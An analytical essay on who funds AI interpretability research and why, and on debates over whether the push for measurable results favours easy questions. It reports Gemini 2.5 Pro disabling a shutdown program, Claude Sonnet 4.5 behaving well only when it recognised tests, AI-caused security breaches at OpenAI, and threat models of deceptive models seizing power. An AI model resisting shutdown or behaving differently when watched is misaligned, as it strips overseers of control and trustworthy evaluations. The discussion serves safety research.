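In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. It counted a model as deceptive when the model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true. Schmidt Sciences argued that interpretability was "uniquely promising" because probing with diagnostic classifiers was the best current way to detect such behaviour.

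Schmidt Sciences planned to have staff and outside reviewers judge proposals by six criteria: fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and cost-effectiveness. These would suit almost any scientific grant, and its priorities are clearer from the more specific requirements. Successful methods had to work in realistic situations, "moving beyond typical academic benchmarks", and beat methods that had no access to a model's weights. The call for proposals excluded work on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders unless researchers also tested whether that work helped people monitor or steer models.

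Schmidt Sciences also welcomed some negative results, such as evidence that ordinary training consistently beats steering based on interpretability. That finding would be of little use to a funder interested mainly in reputation. Although visible progress wasn't the reason for starting the programme, Schmidt Sciences called the programme a pilot and said that signs of meaningful progress might lead to a significantly larger investment.

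The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had broader reasons. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that Bau became the lead investigator of the National Deep Inference Fabric in May 2024. NSF announced a $9 million grant for the project, which lets researchers run experiments on the insides of very large language models over a shared computer system. Many of these models have more than 100 billion parameters, and most universities can't afford the computers needed to study them.

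Safety was one of NSF's aims. Its program director, Eleni Miltsakaki, said the project would help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure. But she also called it an "investment in knowledge itself", and NSF expected it to benefit medicine, linguistics, neuroscience and the humanities. NSF also wanted to train students and give academics access to models that only companies could otherwise study in detail.

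According to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, NSF judged the proposal by its standard criteria of "intellectual merit and broader impacts". Intellectual merit is closer to academic standing than anything in Open Philanthropy's calls, because outside scientists assess it. By August 2025, NSF had committed about $6.2 million of the award, up from $1.6 million at the start.

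Private investors have recently put much larger sums into one company, Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic as one of the others. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures described a customer's problem, calling AI models "notoriously nondeterministic black boxes", and praised the "world-class team" at Goodfire that might solve it.

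In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million, about nine times the total of Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards across all research directions. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives the company's valuation as $1.25 billion. The new investors included Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropy asked for proposals shortly afterward. Goodfire argued that companies are using models for critical decisions even though scientists can't yet explain how the models work.

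Work-Bench, an existing investor in Goodfire, gave a more personal reason, unrelated to research findings or publications. It described its decision as "rooted in community & long-term conviction". It had known Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for more than eight years and had backed a previous company of his. This is a normal reason for a venture investor, who often has to judge the founder before there is much of a business to assess.

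OpenAI's interest in Goodfire seems to have been more urgent. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were then trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A company that needs to know why its models misbehaved has a reason to pay for interpretability whether or not academics respect it. OpenAI's interest suggests that it thought Goodfire's tools might help explain the breaches, but doesn't show that they could have.

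### Sorting the reasons

The table sorts into four kinds the reasons that the charities and NSF published. It omits Goodfire's investors because they hoped to earn a return, which fits none of these kinds.

| Kind of reason | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Safety benefit | The main reason in Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2025 calls and the Schmidt Sciences pilot; a lesser one for the Distill Prize and the Deep Inference Fabric |
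| Visible progress | One fully understood network as a milestone (2021); gains over simpler methods (2025 and Schmidt Sciences); more money if the pilot goes well (Schmidt Sciences) |
| Academic standing | Nowhere a main reason; the nearest examples are NSF's test of intellectual merit and the outside reviewers at Schmidt Sciences |
| Field-building | Meeting clear thinkers (Distill Prize); start-up money for new university laboratories (2025); a national training programme (Deep Inference Fabric) |

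Funders most often cited safety, but that can't fully explain why they chose interpretability, because human feedback, honest AI and agent foundations also have safety arguments. A funder comparing research areas also has to ask which is likely to succeed, so earlier results can influence the choice even when they aren't given as the main reason. Olah's argument for auditing would have been much weaker in 2021 if nobody had worked out what a neuron was doing.

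Funders seem to have raised their standards. In 2021 Olah presented a better understanding of a network as a worthwhile goal in itself, and wrote that Open Philanthropy was interested in work that made general progress towards it. In 2025 Open Philanthropy wanted evidence that such understanding was more useful than simpler methods, at least for practical applications. Schmidt Sciences asked for the same in 2026. Both wanted measurable results of a kind that much of the field's published work had not provided.

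Academic esteem could affect funding decisions, although no funder listed it as a goal. Outside reviewers see who is applying, and Schmidt Sciences asked them to consider the team's expertise, which a strong publication record would help show. A reviewer may still approve an unknown applicant's proposal because the experiments are sound.

### Which came first?

Money may also have created some of the prestige. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why older language-processing researchers adopted the "mechanistic" label: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." They mention three sources of money connected with effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy. They also mention student societies at elite universities that discuss interpretability and existential risk over free meals.

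If they are right, some of the field's academic respectability came from the funding. Professors who began calling their work interpretability brought their reputations and publications to the field, so the grants could look like a response to prestige that the funding had helped create.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's account is plausible, but their evidence doesn't show how much of this happened. They rely on the history of the two communities, public comments by researchers and their own experience of the field, and didn't survey researchers about why they had changed their terminology. A professor might also call next year's paper "mechanistic" but run the same experiment she would have run anyway, in which case money would have changed the field's apparent size more than its research.

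Some recipients of Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards are clear exceptions to the idea that money came before academic standing. Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, was an established academic long before he received his award. His award also shows that some of Open Philanthropy's money reached the older community.

Bau's career shows how funding and reputation can reinforce each other. NSF helped pay for *Network Dissection* in 2017, Open Philanthropy supported him in 2022, and NSF's $9 million followed in 2024. His reputation probably helped when he applied to Open Philanthropy. Its grants may then have helped him produce the research that made him a strong candidate for a national project, but neither funder has said so. This sequence alone doesn't show how much of his later success Open Philanthropy caused.

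Saphra and Wiegreffe expect that if the alignment community turned away from mechanistic interpretability, some of the field's generous funding could disappear, but other researchers would carry on. This suggests a test, though they don't present it as one. If charity funding fell sharply and academics kept publishing, hiring and citing at the same rate, the field's standing would no longer depend on that money, though it would still be unclear whether the money had been necessary to establish it. New funders make the test harder to run, because Schmidt Sciences, NSF or investors might replace whatever the charities withdrew.

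AI companies may also fund interpretability to recruit technical staff, though they would be less likely to publish this reason. Interpretability researchers learn to train models, run large experiments and write the software to analyse them, skills that also qualify them for well-paid jobs building AI products. A company that funds internships or junior posts in interpretability can easily judge the applicants' technical ability, and some of them may later move to commercial work. Conceptual research is much less useful for recruitment, because someone who can write a good proof about ideal reasoners may not be able to train a language model.

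This argument explains why young researchers enter the field better than it explains why companies fund it. Somebody who is unsure about a career in AI safety has a good reason to choose work that other employers value. But a company that mainly needs engineers can hire and train them without paying them to study circuits. Interpretability researchers may also have had the skills already, since people who enjoy machine learning engineering are more likely to choose interpretability over conceptual work. The benefit to recruitment probably makes interpretability easier for a company to support, but it probably isn't the main reason for the support.

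Foundations can also have reasons that they don't publish. Olah advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI in 2016, helped fund the same prize in 2017, and wrote part of its call for proposals in 2021, by which time its staff had known him for at least five years. They may have trusted his judgement about interpretability more than any publication record, but they would have had little reason to say so in a public call.

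Open Philanthropy explained at length why it was inviting applications in 2021, but it listed the recipients without saying why it chose them. No list of rejected applicants exists for comparison. Prestige could easily have mattered more during selection, when the evaluators had to choose between proposals that all promised to make AI safer.

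## Does the demand for publishable results steer interpretability towards easier questions?

In 2025, Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for conceptual research, partly because its staff might not recognize a good proposal. This is reasonable for one funder, but if most funders and reviewers do the same, a field may neglect its most important questions.

Critics compare this to an old joke about a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. He tells a policeman that he lost them in the park, but that he is looking here because this is where the light is. Researchers call this kind of search the streetlight effect. Applied to interpretability, the argument goes:

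1. Funders and reviewers reward work they can assess.
2. The questions that are easy to assess are mostly not the ones that decide whether advanced AI will be safe.
3. So money and talent go to the wrong questions.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the same money or people would achieve more on the harder questions. The table shows how one might test each part.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would test it |
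|---|---|---|
| Funders and reviewers favour work they can assess | Empirical | Whether they more often choose proposals with measurable outcomes when experts rate the proposals equally important |
| Easily assessed questions rarely decide whether advanced AI is safe | Partly a forecast | Which earlier research helps when models misbehave in ways that matter |
| The same resources would achieve more on harder questions | Empirical, but slow to test | Paying comparable researchers to work on each kind of question and comparing the results years later |

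Open Philanthropy's decisions support the first claim, at least for one funder. Critics and defenders disagree mostly about the other two.

### How a field can drift without anyone choosing it

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines two new graduates with short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. After a few months, Alice correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues, and funders keep paying him.

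Differences in who stays can shift a field a long way towards easier problems, even if nobody decides that those problems matter more. In an invented example, 100 newcomers split equally between hard and easy problems, and each year 30% of those on hard problems stay, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. After two years, about 5 people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so almost nine-tenths of the remaining researchers work on easy problems.

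Wentworth acknowledges that the same thing would happen if the easy problems were also the important ones. He mostly assumes they aren't, and links to other essays for the argument. His model therefore explains how a field could drift towards the wrong questions, but it can't show that alignment research has.

He also describes selection inside companies. The head of an AI company meets two safety experts, one whose theory implies that the company should stop racing to build more powerful systems and one whose theory might allow it to continue. The company adopts the second theory because it is convenient, and would do so even if neither expert had ever published a paper.

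Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems without any outside pressure. In his example, Carol realizes that tampering with sensors could make an AI system's failures undetectable. She sees no way to start on this problem, and within seconds she turns back to an easier one. She finds a justification only afterwards, such as the hope that the easier version will help with near-term systems. If many researchers are like Carol, a foundation could stop asking for measurable results and still get few proposals on the hard problems.

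This part of Wentworth's account is hard to test because he treats researchers' defences of their work as likely rationalizations. One later reviewer of the post complained of "armchair psychologizing" and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers sensibly prioritizing tractable problems. Another, more favourable reviewer found the account of Carol insightful, but thought that people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

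Conceptual work may also have declined for a simpler reason. According to a comment on Wentworth's post, many people concluded that any approach like agent foundations was hopeless when MIRI, the leading organization, "essentially declared defeat". On this account, the demand for publishable results had little to do with the decline.

Newcomers' choices also suggest that funders were not the only influence. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reports in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that 14 of the 16 research projects at the end of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were about interpretability in June 2023. He also reports that one organization's interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability places at MATS were among the most competitive, and he worried that rejected applicants were losing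 motivation. Some newcomers may have been anticipating where the jobs and grants would be, but Segerie recalls that he chose interpretability because he wanted to use his mathematical background.

### The case against interpretability in 2023

Segerie was responding to Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie thought most of them failed, usually because another method would work better.

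One item on the list was predicting what future models will do. Nanda's example was the sudden improvement in copying that occurs when induction heads form. Segerie pointed out that researchers could detect this improvement without looking inside the model, by regularly asking it to copy a random sequence. Interpretability explained the change afterwards, as it did with grokking.

Segerie had two objections to the hope of catching deceptive models. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only levels seven and eight would help against deception, and Segerie thought the field had reached level two. His second objection, taken from Hubinger, would apply even if the tools were excellent. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may likewise contain no plan for doing so. An auditor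 would then find nothing, but the model might still seize power when it had the opportunity.

Segerie was most confident in his criticism of "enumerative safety", which means listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it is good at recognizing guns. He argued that the worrying properties are broad abilities such as hacking, or a model's knowledge of its own situation. That knowledge draws on ordinary features, such as those for the date and the user's needs, so removing those features would make the model less useful.

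Some of this criticism is now out of date. Segerie thought searching through combinations of neurons was computationally intractable, but later in 2023 sparse autoencoders gave researchers a practical way to try. They don't solve the problem with the gun feature, because a longer list of features doesn't show which combinations are dangerous. Anthropic's later tests with deliberately flawed models also showed that interpretability tools could at least help with an audit.

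One of his predictions has held up better. He thought that if Google DeepMind ever found deception in a language model, it would probably do so by ordinary prompting. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem that DeepMind's interpretability team has since investigated. While solving a series of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro was notified that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

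The team specialised in interpretability, but it solved the problem without looking inside the model. The researchers began by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Gemini seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

But Nanda and colleagues also describe a case in which tests of outward behaviour failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a steering vector (a direction in the model's activations) for this awareness. When the team subtracted it during the tests, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

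The 8% is only an estimate, since subtracting a vector might disturb something else, and the method removed only part of the awareness. Still, it gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%. Segerie had expected some other method to do better almost every time, but in this case the ordinary tests had failed.

### Too easy or too hard?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a different complaint in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argued that more than a decade of work by talented people and millions of dollars had brought "roughly nonexistent" returns.

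They list techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed, including feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. In another case, from 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT and saw a clear pattern, but in a different collection of text the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to carry out one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they explained only part of what the model was doing.

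Hendrycks and Hiscott think such results are to be expected, because an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes and a person can't work with an explanation much longer than a paragraph. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, as a meteorologist studies weather systems instead of single molecules. Hendrycks has worked on one such approach, representation engineering, so he had some reason to favour it.

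Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is almost the opposite of the streetlight argument. Wentworth describes researchers who choose problems they can solve, while Hendrycks and Hiscott describe researchers who seek a complete explanation that they probably can't reach. Both criticisms could be right if researchers justify the field by its hardest goal and publish on its easiest examples. Wang's circuit fits this description quite well. Finding deception in an advanced model is a strong reason to fund circuits research, but the circuit explains how an old, small model chooses between "Mary" and "John".

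Hendrycks and Hiscott also explain the field's support differently. They say the attention it receives should depend on its track record, not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They suggest it attracts researchers with a taste for neat explanations. Someone who had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of safety problems was blunter in a comment on Nanda's post, blaming "genius worship" of Olah. That would be a kind of prestige, but it would belong to one person and not depend on publication.

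Potts responds to the argument from complexity by saying that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems which people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and that biologists haven't given up. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the task is impossible in principle. It gives less reason to expect short explanations, because Jonas and Kording's methods failed to explain a microprocessor, which people also built.

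His stronger reply is that interpretability research has produced useful results. The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models, and careful study of how models keep track of word order helped to make very long inputs possible. Segerie had also mentioned the better designs, but he counted them as a harm because they could help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

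Potts advises interpretability researchers to do deeper theoretical work, study things people care about, improve models more often and "diversify away from AI safety". Following this advice might win over more of his academic colleagues but give safety charities less reason to fund the field.

### Problems that leaders can see

Research might also do harm by solving the problems that are easiest to see. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment for many years, divides safety problems into legible and illegible ones, and calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it.

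Leaders are unlikely to release a model while they know it has a serious unsolved problem. Solving that problem therefore brings the release forward, which leaves less time to solve any "illegible" problems, meaning those that leaders haven't understood. Suppose researchers need three years to solve an illegible problem. If they fix every known problem within one year, the company will release the model two years too early. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

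The argument holds only if leaders will wait. If competition would make them release the model anyway, fixing a known problem prevents some harm without bringing the release forward. By working on problems that leaders understand, researchers may also learn what they need to know to solve the others.

Interpretability could fall on either side of Dai's division. A tool that reliably fixed a known failure would give a company one less reason to wait. The Sonnet 4.5 audit showed that a reassuring test result was misleading, which gave the company another reason to wait. Olah's 2021 argument for looking for unanticipated problems fits Dai's priorities fairly well.

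The greater danger may be interpretability research that reassures people without finding anything. Segerie feared that some safety research mainly helps large laboratories look responsible, and that attractive explanations give a false sense of control. *What just happened?* more broadly accuses "pragmatic alignment" of helping the three leading AI companies advance in the name of safety. That accusation covers alignment research in general, so interpretability may deserve little or none of the blame.

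### Could the same people work on something harder?

Even if the harder questions matter more, moving interpretability researchers to them might achieve little. Someone who is good at training models and running experiments may have no talent for the mathematics of ideal reasoning. People also rarely do good work for long on a problem if they never seem to make progress or aren't sure what the problem is. In interpretability, by contrast, a researcher can predict what will happen when she changes a feature and often find out the same day whether she was right.

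Wentworth's own view partly supports this reply. He thinks progress on the core problems requires roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and that most people entering the field don't have it. He wants to recruit physicists and keep them mostly separate from the existing community. If he is right, most interpretability researchers would not have solved the hard problems anyway, so the main loss is the money that could have paid for somebody else. (The review that accused him of psychologizing also says he is wrong about the technical background of people at MATS.)

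Some people doubt that researchers should focus on the work that looks harder. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues that practically all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and crude fixes, and expects the same of alignment. It therefore doubts Paul Christiano's attempt to solve alignment through mathematical proofs. It also describes mechanistic interpretability as probably the "most broadly respected direction in the field", which shows that the work already had considerable prestige among people worried about AI risk.

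Progress in deep learning was easy to see because better models got better scores. But a model that was deceiving its developers might also get good scores, as Sonnet 4.5 did for a more innocent reason. So experience with building models is an uncertain guide to making them safe.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo made a more general reply in a comment on Segerie's post. He thought it was a mistake to demand a detailed account of the benefits of new scientific research, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This answers people who want every project to have a clear route to safety. However, MIRI defended agent foundations in much the same way, so Ngo's argument doesn't favor interpretability, and a funder's only reason to prefer it is its quicker feedback.

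*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that a critic like Segerie has to show that interpretability wouldn't noticeably help in the vast majority of plausible futures, while a defender only has to show that it would in some reasonably likely ones. This argument may justify funding some interpretability research, but it doesn't settle how much.

Researchers can sometimes make harder questions publishable by finding a way to score the answers. A few years ago, nobody had a good way to score attempts to discover a model's hidden goals. Anthropic's tests with planted flaws, including a hidden goal, provided one. The people running the tests knew the answer in advance, so outsiders could judge who had succeeded. Goals that arise by accident may be much harder to find than planted ones, but searching for a planted goal is closer to the question that worries funders than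 finding a curve detector is.

Critics reply that people who study easier problems often say they will get to the hard ones later. Sometimes they do, and a funder can check by asking what a project's researchers would have to find before moving on, then following up in two years.

### Two ideas of progress

Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument among themselves since 2025. In its summary of the "pragmatic" programme, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards that goal, and said most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, such as large models reasoning at length and acting in complex environments. Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that one of the field's founding figures thought its most ambitious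 vision was "probably dead".

The new approach starts from a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers usually can't study this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on current ones. For example, the goal might be to test future models that can tell when they are being tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that recognition in a current model. Nanda and colleagues say researchers need a different task if succeeding at the chosen one wouldn't convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

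Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, including ones that ignore the model's internals. The team still allows curiosity-driven projects, but suggests a time limit, often about two weeks, after which the researchers should show they have found something useful. It regrets spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders copy activations more accurately, because it learned little from the accuracy scores about what the method was good for.

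Nanda's team also makes a streetlight argument, from inside the field, but gives a different cause. They think interpretability researchers, including themselves, are too fond of elaborate and intellectually satisfying techniques, and their programme involves accepting duller ones. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called diagnostic classifiers, or probes, "really boring" but said that they work. A student may find such techniques harder to accept than a team at Google would, since reviewers often want new methods and probes are not new.

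Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each printout is a small and possibly misleading clue. A debugger shows the program's whole state and can reveal several of the programmer's false assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

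Gao disagrees that the ambitious goal lacks feedback. One test he favours starts with a written explanation of when a feature is active. Researchers use the explanation to predict the feature's activation, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and check whether the model still works as well. A vague explanation will lead to bad predictions, which make the model perform worse. Gao says the strictest tests of this general kind that researchers can devise give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

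Gao says that few people want to write a paper about a circuit that is about as impressive as an earlier one but passes a much stricter test. Such a result is real progress, but it looks like something readers have already seen. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour. His complaint is probably the clearest evidence in this debate that the demand for publishable results distorts interpretability, and it comes from a defender of the field. On his account, researchers still choose ambitious subjects but have too little reason to test their answers rigorously.

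Recent work by Gao's team suggests what he considers progress. The 26 attention heads in Wang's circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao's team reports circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, more than 200 times fewer. The team also used a slightly harder test, replacing the rest of the model with averages from the whole range of training text instead of from very similar sentences.

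The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao admits, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while Wang's team had to explain a model that already existed. Gao hopes to produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and to learn from it how to do the same for GPT-2. Both are far less capable than the models that companies sell in late 2026.

A commenter on his post doubted that full understanding was possible. The commenter argued that to be certain of even one answer about a model, a person would have to rule out relevant structure everywhere else in it, which is more detail than anyone can take in. The commenter then asked how settling for an answer that is merely more reliable than usual would differ from the pragmatic approach.

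A supporter replied that pragmatic tools may stop working once developers rely on them. Suppose a company trained a model until the company's steering vector for test awareness no longer detected anything. The model might have become less aware of tests, or it might have started to represent that awareness differently. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause and be harder to evade.

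The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gao's critic wanted the ambitious work to continue as part of a wider mix of research, and Nanda's team agrees that some of the field should do basic science. The pragmatic side is still fairly small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, while Wiblin puts the whole field in the hundreds.

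### When a score becomes the only visible progress

The pragmatic approach could create its own bias towards what is easy to measure. A project can teach researchers how a model works without improving the score on a safety task, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a team discovers how a model keeps track of who is giving it instructions, but its method catches no more failures than a simple prompt does. The project has failed as measured by the task, and a funder might reasonably stop paying for it. If this keeps happening, the surviving projects will be the ones that improved a score, whether or not anyone learned much from them.

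*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic programme, identifies a related risk, which economists call Goodhart's law. The harder researchers work to improve a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the real goal. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of these cases but miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

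The team tries to address this by continually looking for ways a task could mislead, and changing the task when it does. It also counts some tests of understanding, such as making a surprising prediction about a model and checking it, as proxy tasks. These precautions should help, but only if researchers are willing to abandon a task they are doing well on, and a good score is easier to publish than an admission that the score no longer means much.

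Lindsey's team at Anthropic works slightly differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, it starts with an interesting question and tries many tools until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not as a guide during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. So the team that produced the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the pragmatic programme's leading example, follows its curiosity more than Nanda recommends for most people.

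Another commenter on Nanda's post went further and objected to planning research around its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a ten-year deadline would probably not have helped them. The commenter also thought deep learning had advanced by chasing measurable scores instead of trying to understand thought. Somebody replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both descriptions seem accurate, but a funder would still have to decide how to divide its money between ambitious theoretical work and modest improvements.

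In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues suggest judging interpretability by whether it helps people make concrete decisions or interventions outside interpretability research. This standard falls between understanding and scores. Saphra and Wiegreffe are among the co-authors, so people from the older academic tradition are now asking for practical results too.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit meets this standard at least in part, because it changed how Anthropic could test a model before release. It is weaker evidence that interpretability can change a release decision, since Anthropic released the model anyway. It is hard to find public cases from 2026 in which an interpretability finding by itself stopped, delayed or reversed a deployment. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire show interest at most. A published account of what a company learned from looking inside a misbehaving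 model, and what it then did differently, would be much better evidence.
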